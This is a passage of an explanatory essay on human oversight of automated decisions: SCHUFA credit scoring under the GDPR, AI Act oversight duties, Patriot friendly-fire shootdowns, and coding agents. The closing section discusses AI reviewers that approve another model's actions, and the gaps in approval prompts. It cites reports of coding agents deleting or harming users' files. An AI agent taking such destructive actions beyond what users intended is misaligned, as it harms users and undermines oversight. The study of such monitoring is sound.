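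This second argument is a persuasive case for requiring explanations, but it does not by itself prove that a score is a decision. Legislators could close the gap by requiring agencies to explain every score, however clients use it. The American Fair Credit Reporting Act takes roughly this approach. According to Genicot, agencies must disclose scores to consumers for a reasonable fee, along with the key factors that lowered them. The CJEU, however, had to apply the GDPR as written, which ties the stronger right of access to automated decisions.

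In the seven-stage sequence, SCHUFA placed the decision at the stage where the bank approves or refuses the application. The ruling moves the legal decision back to the estimation stage if the bank follows the estimate closely enough. This makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by hiring a clerk to sign refusals. The signature may raise doubts about whether the bank's own act is solely automated, but the clerk has no part in calculating the score.

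The ruling does not ban credit scores. Article 22 allows an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

Unlike an approver who signs every refusal, this reviewer becomes involved only when an applicant objects. The applicant may bring information that nobody at the bank had, such as proof that an unpaid debt belongs to someone with the same name. But an applicant who does not know why the bank refused her may never object.

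### Two banks, one score

Imagine two banks, Linden and Hafen, that buy scores from the same agency. Each receives 1,000 applications from people with low scores.

At Linden, software drafts a refusal whenever the score is below 91 per cent, and a clerk signs it. She refuses 980 applicants and makes an exception for 20 long-standing customers. At Hafen, a loan officer reads each applicant's payslips and bank statements, phones if something is unclear, and considers the score as one factor among several. Hafen refuses 600 applicants.

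Linden draws strongly on the agency's score, so the agency has made an automated decision about Linden's applicants. The clerk formally makes the decision, but the score and the cut-off have already effectively determined it. Hafen gave loans to 400 people with low scores, so it is hard to say that the score played the determining role the CJEU described. Someone who applied to both banks would therefore have Article 22 rights against the agency because of Linden's practice but not because of Hafen's.

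The refusal rate is an imperfect measure, however. Suppose a local factory is closing and Hafen's officers refuse 950 of the 1,000 because the payslips show jobs that are about to disappear. Hafen then also refuses almost all low scorers, although its officers would have refused most of them without seeing a score.

An auditor could separate the two explanations by giving staff the same files with good scores in place of the bad ones. If refusals fell from 98 to 5 per cent at Linden and from 95 to 92 per cent at Hafen, the score would be decisive at Linden and nearly irrelevant at Hafen. The CJEU did not have such evidence. It takes the facts from the national court, and the Wiesbaden court's finding concerned how often banks refuse.

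### How strongly is "strongly"?

The judgment sets no percentage threshold. The phrase "almost all cases" clearly covers Linden, but it gives little guidance on a bank that refuses three-quarters of low scorers, or one whose officers need a manager's permission to overrule the score.

Genicot raises a further difficulty. The score's legal status depends on what the buyer does with it, yet some of the agency's duties to inform people arise before it processes their data. The agency would therefore have to know in advance whether its score will be a decision. Employers and insurers also use credit scores, and may give them quite different weight. If Hafen halved its staff and the remaining officers began to follow the score, the score would legally become a decision even though the agency had changed nothing.

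I hesitate to call that unfair to the agency, which chooses its clients and writes the contracts. It could require banks to report how they use scores, and stop selling to those that refuse. But a bank can promise individual review in a contract and still give its officers four minutes per file, so such promises would need checking.

Genicot suggests that the law could treat every score from a credit agency as a decision. Nobody would then have to argue about whether a lender relied "strongly" on a score. But the law would also prohibit scores that hardly influence anybody, with only three exceptions, which seems heavy-handed if the main aim is to let people see and correct what an agency believes about them.

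### Explanations and a German bill

The CJEU ruled on explanations again in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation would not. If the company invokes trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

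An explanation of that kind makes the right to contest a decision much more useful. An applicant who reads "Your score would have been 92 per cent without the unpaid bill from 2022" knows which entry to dispute, which they would not learn from a list of 200 coefficients.

Section 31 of Germany's data protection act regulates the use of scores. The Wiesbaden court doubted that it could also authorise agencies to create them, as one of the exceptions in Article 22 would require. In 2024 the German government proposed a new section, 37a, that covered both activities. It would have barred agencies from basing scores on home addresses, names, data from social networks or payments into and out of bank accounts. The bill lapsed when the early election of February 2025 ended the parliamentary term.

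### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, its package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's wording. Article 22 would state that automated decisions are allowed only under the three existing exceptions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. A decision could also count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

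The second change matters more to a loan applicant. A bank can nearly always have a person read the file, so on a strict reading of "necessary" it does not need to automate the decision and cannot rely on the contract exception. The Commission's wording removes that argument. Linden could then automate its refusals more confidently, though applicants would keep the right to human intervention.

Member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted the first change. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the change's apparent removal. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that a draft from May 2026 again describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But that draft, the Council's *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026* (2026),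 appears to keep the substance of the second change. According to its preamble, a company may automate a decision even if a human could also make it.

None of this is law yet, so the existing Article 22 still applies. The governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and talks can begin once the European Parliament adopts its own position (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). Neither the Commission's wording nor the May draft redefines "decision", so the SCHUFA ruling would probably survive both.

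### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Meaningful human involvement can take a bank's decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. But the EU's AI Act applies even when a person makes the final choice, so Hafen cannot avoid it by having someone read every file. The Act classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

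- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

A separate article obliges the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

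Article 14 does not generally require anyone to use these abilities on a particular case. A bank could comply by having an officer approve each refusal, or by letting the software act while an officer watches and can stop it. The stop button is less useful for loans than for a moving machine, because stopping the software does not give a loan to an applicant it has already refused. For that applicant, the power to reverse an output matters most.

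Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is a true approval stage, and one reviewer's refusal to confirm is enough to prevent action, unlike in breast screening, where colleagues settle a disagreement.

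Because both reviewers must confirm a match, the rule is good at stopping false matches but somewhat worse at preserving correct ones. Suppose each reviewer confirms 10 per cent of false matches and 90 per cent of correct ones. If their errors are independent, which is doubtful when both see the same match score, together they confirm only 1 per cent of false matches but 81 per cent of correct ones. The rule therefore reduces the risk of arresting a stranger but increases the risk of losing a suspect.

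The exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national legislators may waive the requirement for a second person if they consider it disproportionate. Police might want this when they are searching for a kidnapped child, for example. But false matches can also do the most harm in these areas, so the value of the safeguard will depend heavily on how freely legislators use the exception.

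The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in June 2026 the Parliament and the Council postponed them. According to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), by Leaseurope, the federation of European leasing companies, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. Until December 2027, a refused credit applicant has to rely mainly on the GDPR and on consumer and equality law.

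### Do overseers correct biased recommendations?

Article 14 is based on the assumption that someone who understands a system and can overrule it will prevent at least some of the harm. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. For some, the advice came from a system that discriminated, and for others from one programmed to be fair.

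The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their choices were less biased by gender when the advice came from the fair system, although their own prejudices still had some effect. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and lacked guidance on when to override the AI. The problem may therefore lie partly in what employers ask of overseers. For example, a loan officer whose bonus depends on avoiding defaults has little reason to question a refusal.

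In a hiring experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen job applicants with help from simulated AI systems. Without AI, or with an unbiased system, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90 per cent of cases. The AI therefore did more than reinforce an existing bias. However, the systems were simulated, and nobody's career or bonus was at stake.

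*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports more mixed results. In three Dutch experiments, participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice more often when it fitted stereotypes about a group. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not show this pattern. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, vigilance is possible, but a bank would need another way to maintain it.

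Even an alert overseer will struggle to notice unfairness that shows only across many cases. Suppose a score leads a bank to refuse 30 per cent of applicants from one group and 24 per cent of equally creditworthy applicants from another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an analyst would need about 850 files from each group. An officer who handles ten files a day would need eight months to see all 1,700 or so, and she would have to record each applicant's group and the outcome. An auditor with the bank's database could make the same comparison in an afternoon.

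### Oversight as a source of legitimacy

Drawing on earlier evidence of this kind, Ben Green, an American researcher on technology policy, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He found that people mostly cannot perform the oversight the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore give governments a reason to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing their problems. The human overseer is also a convenient person to blame when such a system fails.

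Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to be able to review and approve that justification before the agency adopted the system.

I find the demand for evidence convincing, and it applies easily to banks. Before relying on its clerk, Linden could measure what share of errors she catches. Democratic approval is harder to apply because voters do not usually approve a private lender's methods, though a financial regulator could do something similar. Institutional review also cannot replace a person in every case. It may establish that a score is accurate on average, but someone still has to listen to the applicant whose file contains another person's debt.

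In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that lawmakers who worry about an algorithm's weaknesses often just add a human. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers in the trap assume that the combination will have the strengths of both, but it can also have new weaknesses. For example, a clerk may stop reading files because the score is usually right. The paper takes no position on whether a person or an algorithm should make a given decision.

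They want lawmakers to specify the human's role. Someone may be there to correct errors or bias, to keep the system running in an emergency, to give reasons, to protect the dignity of those affected, to bear responsibility or simply to slow things down. Some roles do not even require her to improve decisions, such as preserving a job. For a refused loan, several of these roles would call for different powers and different tests:

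| Role | What the loan officer would need | How a regulator could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct errors | The applicant's own records and the power to overrule the score | Plant files with known mistakes and count the corrections |
| Correct bias | Outcomes for hundreds of applicants, by group | Compare refusal rates for equally creditworthy people |
| Give reasons | An explanation of the score from the agency | Check whether applicants can dispute a specific entry |
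| Protect dignity | Time to hear the applicant | Ask applicants whether anyone listened |
| Bear responsibility | Control that matches her liability | Compare her powers with the penalties she faces |
| Slow the process | A delay before the refusal takes effect | Count the refusals that change during the delay |

The same officer may do well in one row and badly in another. If she listens patiently for half an hour but cannot change the outcome, she may protect the applicant's dignity or insult it, but she cannot correct an error in the decision.

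Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of how not to regulate. The final Article 14 keeps nearly the same list of abilities for overseers, and its general aim of reducing risk still leaves open which role they should play. The two-person rule for biometric matches is more specific, because it is clearly meant to correct errors.

They point to the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as better models, and they want rules to cover the technology, the people and the organisation together. A lending rule of this kind might limit how many files an officer handles in a day, require the bank to show her the entries behind each score, and forbid it from penalising her for overruling a score.

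## Patriot air defence: a human veto instead of a human approval

Patriot, in service since the 1980s, is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. A Patriot crew may have one minute to decide whether an object on their radar screen is an enemy missile, and a mistake in either direction can kill people. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The crew that hit the Tornado chose to fire, whereas the F/A-18 may have been shot down because of an order that an officer meant only as preparation.

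### Two firing modes

A battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. The radar tracks an object, and a computer compares its flight with stored criteria and shows the crew a symbol for the type of object, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signals. The battery also sends a coded radio query called IFF (identification friend or foe), which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. A battalion command centre connects the batteries and should give them a wider picture of the airspace.

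John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. These are roughly levels 5 and 6 on the 1978 scale of automation. An operator can also abort an interceptor already in the air.

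The computer therefore handles most of the observation and estimation in both modes. Switching to automatic removes the approval stage and leaves the crew with a veto.

Patriot's engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for a person to direct each engagement. The Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war. Hawley warned in 1992 that relying on the automatic mode would lead to trouble, but his warning had no effect.

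### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait at night when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no answer. They had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

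According to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the battery was in semi-automatic mode and needed human approval to fire. The crew therefore had more control than a veto would have given them, but they approved a wrong classification. We can't blame this accident on replacing approval with a veto.

The inquiry found eight groups of contributory factors. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered models worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could not query a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States,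 so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that the computer fired by itself.

In practice, only the crew could have stopped the launch, by waiting. The inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on recognising false alarms.

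The computer already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria for identifying a hostile missile, so the failed IFF query was far from the independent confirmation it probably seemed to be. A crew that sees the missile symbol and then notes the missing reply may count the same evidence twice.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any further launch. They ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby, which let them stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. Eleven days after the first accident, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to his aircraft carrier.

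There are two accounts of how this happened. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the published summary from Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East. One battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was aimed at it. This agreement made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

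In Hawley's account, nobody meant to order a launch. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

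The accounts differ on whether the radars misread the real aircraft or tracked something that was not there, and on whether anyone ordered a launch. Hawley had access to the people who investigated the accidents, and his version explains why the standby rule failed. But the official summary comes from the responsible command, so both questions remain open. Neither account gives the length of the decision window. In both, the command centre could have prevented the launch by withholding its order, and an operator might still have aborted the interceptor in flight.

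If Hawley is right, the standby rule had effectively turned the veto back into an approval, but disguised it:

| Setting | If nobody acts | What leads to a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | An operator authorises the engagement |
| Automatic, launchers ready | Launch | The computer classifies a track as a valid target |
| Automatic, launchers on standby | No launch | Someone brings the launchers to ready while the computer holds such a track |

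The order in the last row sounds like an instruction only to prepare the launchers, but it also counted as consent to fire. A safer design would have required a separate command to fire.

### What a veto changes

With a veto, silence counts as consent. We can calculate how much this matters. Suppose that the computer has classified a friendly aircraft as a missile. Let *q* be the chance that the operator finishes checking before time runs out, and *d* the chance that a finished check reveals the error. With a veto, the wrong shot goes ahead unless the operator both finishes and finds the error:

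*P*(wrong shot with a veto) = 1 − *q* · *d*.

If the shot needs approval, and the operator approves only after a finished check, it goes ahead only when the check finishes but misses the error:

*P*(wrong shot with approval) = *q* · (1 − *d*).

The two rates differ by 1 − *q*, the chance that the operator runs out of time. If operators finish half their checks and a finished check finds 60 per cent of errors, 70 per cent of wrong shots go ahead with a veto and 20 per cent with approval. But when the missile is real, requiring approval would let it through with the same probability, 1 − *q*, so half of all real missiles would get through while the operator was still checking.

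Giving the operator more time reduces the difference between a veto and an approval, while better information makes both safer. If the screen shows only the computer's conclusion, *d* is close to zero. An operator who has time to press the button will then approve nearly every wrong shot, so the veto and the approval are equally useless. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was nearly in this position.

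To judge a missile symbol, a crew also needs to know how rare missiles are. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles during some 41,000 coalition flights. An air defence system that wrongly shot at only one flight in 20,500 would hit two friendly aircraft in such a campaign. Two of the eleven American Patriot engagements (18 per cent) did hit friendly aircraft. All nine genuine targets were ballistic missiles, so the only "anti-radiation missile" that an American Patriot engaged was the Tornado, a friendly aircraft.

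Asking more people does not help much if they all depend on the same kind of equipment. In Central Command's account, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for a missile. They had similar radars and software, and each had heard that the others saw a missile, so they could all make the same mistake. A flight plan, a radar of a different type or a call to the air force would have been a better check. The Defense Science Board found that the connections for sharing such information between air defence systems were "simply not there".

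Even with good information, the crew has to pay attention. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very poor at this kind of supervision, and that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the Army's own inquiry considered Patriot too deadly a weapon for crews with so little training.

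### When waiting costs lives

One argument for automatic fire is Patriot's record against the ballistic missiles it was deployed to stop. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did. None of these missiles killed anyone or caused any damage.

Slides from a course published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and six to seven for another. Crews have less time to decide, since the radar must first find and classify the missile, and the interceptor must reach it. According to the slides, a missile that gets through could kill thousands, especially if it carried chemical weapons, while a mistaken launch would kill fewer than ten people.

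The same reasoning that sets a lender's threshold applies here. If a wrong launch costs *F* lives and a missed missile costs *M*, firing saves lives on average whenever the probability that the missile is real is above

*F* / (*F* + *M*).

With two lives at risk in the aircraft and 1,000 on the ground, the crew should fire if the chance of a real missile is above 0.2 per cent. On these figures, a commander who demanded near certainty would be reckless. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado thought they were defending themselves. If an anti-radiation missile would have killed, for example, five people at the battery, the threshold rises to about 29 per cent. The formula also assumes that the crew must choose now. If waiting another twenty seconds would change the classification, as the British inquiry thought likely, the best choice may be to wait and look again.

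After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force imposed a strict approval rule that barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for this, and that the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody found out how many people might have died because of the rule. An Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) also recommended operating the system manually.

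Hawley himself accepts automatic fire against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm human operators. A compromise that allows automatic fire at ballistic missiles but requires approval for anything that might be an aircraft depends on the system classifying targets correctly. By Hawley's account, the batteries that hit the F/A-18 were in an automatic mode for ballistic missiles.

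*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) suggests dividing the problem by environment instead. Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy, so he authorised his men to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. He still wants people to make lethal decisions in ground combat, where they must judge intentions. He concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or in structured airspace, where there is less to confuse a sensor. The Patriot losses are a reason to apply that exception narrowly. Hawley describes the airspace in which Patriot operates as cluttered and ambiguous, and in 2003 it was full of friendly aircraft.

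CNAS argues that people are useful even when they miss the first error. A faulty autonomous weapon could repeat its mistake until it ran out of ammunition, and every copy might share the fault. People tend to make different mistakes, and after the Patriot accidents they stepped in before more occurred. This is a good argument for giving people the power to shut a system down. In the Patriot case, however, commanders provided the protection by changing the rules between engagements, rather than an operator vetoing a shot. Uniform training can also make people's mistakes more alike than CNAS assumes.

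### Who took the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies technology and society, argues that a human operator in a highly automated system can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology's reputation, even though the operator had little control over the technology. The name comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

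The Patriot cases fit this idea only partly. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and that nobody faced charges or discipline. The British inquiry listed the crew's training alongside the software criteria, the faulty IFF and the flight routes.

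Hawley reports that, after the F/A-18 was shot down, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and attributed it to hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command ultimately decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, an Air Force veteran, also said that he did not hold the "young men" responsible.

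In his request to Hawley's laboratory, Vane also began with the operators, in whom he saw a "lack of vigilance". The laboratory placed most of the responsibility elsewhere. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but the developers did not fully fix the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. *Machine Failing* (2024) makes a similar argument about four military accidents, including the Patriot losses, and traces them to software decisions made decades earlier.

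So the operators mostly escaped formal blame, contrary to what Elish's idea would suggest. The inquiries identified bad decisions about software, training and equipment, but the published findings name nobody who faced consequences for them. Auditors who excuse the operator should also ask who chose the criteria and who knew about the test results.

Some of the lessons reached the crews. According to Hawley, by 2017 trainees were learning to question the system's classifications, and the Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot shots. But mistakes like those of 2003 continued to occur in tests of new software, especially in situations operators had not rehearsed. The danger also extends beyond Patriot. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that in December 2024 a US Navy cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, shot down an American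 F/A-18 and almost hit another.

### What American policy requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, points out that this standard falls far short of the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want.

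The directive allows a commander to exercise judgement by deciding where to place a battery, which targets it may engage and when to switch it to automatic, without requiring a person to approve each shot. This flexibility makes sense, since a salvo of ballistic missiles and a single unclear track call for different treatment. But a requirement for "appropriate" judgement is hard to enforce. Hawley says the same of an older requirement for "positive human control", which officials considered satisfied by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

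In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, Bloomberg reports. That month President Trump ordered the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026).

Bloomberg also obtained the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April but did not publish. The doctrine describes current practice as one in which a human in the loop initiates actions, and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would replace human approval with a human veto for a much wider range of targets than incoming missiles. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI and leaves commanders responsible for obeying the law of war.

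A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes future plans. However, a Patriot in automatic mode selects and fires at targets unless somebody intervenes, so the official's statement is true only if the Pentagon does not count Patriot's software as AI or uses "in the loop" more loosely than engineers do.

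Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing an organisation for such weapons. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a memorandum of 30 September 2026 that sets out a path to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that an internal memo had since set the first deadlines.

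Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls on Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. The Pentagon can rewrite a directive by itself, but not a statute. However, a law that only required human approval would have permitted the shot at the Tornado. A useful law would also have to specify what the approver must be able to check and what a unit should do if it loses contact with headquarters.

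How much time people spend checking targets is disputed even when no missile is approaching. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli intelligence officers had used a program called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for bombing. One officer, speaking anonymously, said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

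Officers may have lacked time for an independent examination even if a rule required one, and anonymous testimony cannot establish how common 20-second checks were. Records of how long each review took and how often reviewers rejected a target would help answer both questions. A Patriot crew's deadline depends on the speed of the incoming missile, but when an army chooses targets for its own strikes, its commanders can often allow more time for each check by accepting fewer strikes.

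## Coding agents: approving plans, approving commands, and AI reviewers

Coding agents are AI programs that write software and run commands on a person's computer. A Patriot crew might fire a few times in a war, but a programmer who supervises a coding agent may answer hundreds of permission requests in a day, nearly all harmless. Two widely used agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can now send most of these requests to an *AI reviewer*, a second model that approves or denies the actions of the first.

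### Three points at which a person can step in

Suppose a programmer at the furniture maker asks an agent to make the company's web shop load faster. The agent consists of a language model and a program around it. The model proposes one step, such as opening a file, changing a line of code or running a command. The program carries out the step and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times before the web shop loads faster.

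The programmer can intervene at three points. Before changing anything, the agent can present a *plan*, for example to compress the photographs, remove an unused component and rewrite the page that lists the chairs. While it works, it can ask her permission before running each *command*. At the end, she can review the *finished change*, usually as a "diff", which shows the lines the agent added and removed.

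Reviewing the finished change works as approval for the web shop's new code, which cannot go live without it, but only as an audit of the commands the agent has already run. If the agent deleted the original photographs on Tuesday, rejecting its code on Wednesday will not restore them.

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code may read files and run commands to explore, but it normally cannot edit the code until the user approves its plan. She can also rewrite the plan in a text editor or ask the agent to rethink it, which gives her more power than the finance manager with her two buttons. When she approves the plan, she chooses whether to check each edit herself or leave that to the AI reviewer. If she chooses the reviewer, the plan may be the last thing she approves before the finished change.

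### What the approver can see

| Point | What the approver sees | What may stay hidden | What a refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The approach and main steps, in ordinary language | The individual commands, and problems the agent has yet to meet | The agent plans again before changing anything |
| Command | The text of one command | What the command will do on this computer | One action does not run |
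| Finished change | Every line the agent added or removed | Files it read, deleted or sent elsewhere along the way | The code stays out of the product, but earlier actions stand |

The prompt to approve a command is the most frequent of the three and the least informative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the prompts in existing products and finds that plans and diffs give the user the most information, while most prompts show a raw command on a single line.

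The text of a command may not even determine what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine command that deletes old build files and then rebuilds the program. A separate file in the project specifies what to delete, which could be a folder of temporary files in one project and the source code and its entire history in another. Even a careful reader who sees only the command cannot tell which it will delete.

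*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information (a few cases involved both). These reports can't be used to estimate how often a prompt prevented damage, because people don't report cases where their files were unharmed.

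A diff is much more informative, but it may be very long. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). More than half found large changes difficult to review, and 69 per cent agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the code agents produce.

Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70 against 43 per cent). This gap remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it because heavy users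 may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. All of these findings are based on developers' own reports of their behaviour.

Only 20 per cent of them logged or audited what their agents did. In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) describes a fuller arrangement for its own staff. The company records requests, approval decisions and results. When a computer raises a security alert, an AI system examines these records and passes its analysis to the security team. The company can then ask who approved a harmful command, and on what information.

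### Why people reject plans and approve commands

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic suggests that many users click through the prompts by reflex.

The 97 per cent approval rate does not prove this unless we also know how many of the requests deserved a refusal. If 999 commands in 1,000 are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of all commands. OpenAI's AI reviewer approves about 99 per cent of the requests it receives, and boredom is not a plausible explanation for that.

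A programmer may also reject a plan that is not dangerous. One who wanted smaller photographs, for example, prevents wasted work rather than harm by rejecting a plan to rewrite the chair page. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, the most common reasons for interrupting an agent were that it had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent) or was changing more than the developer had requested (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command.

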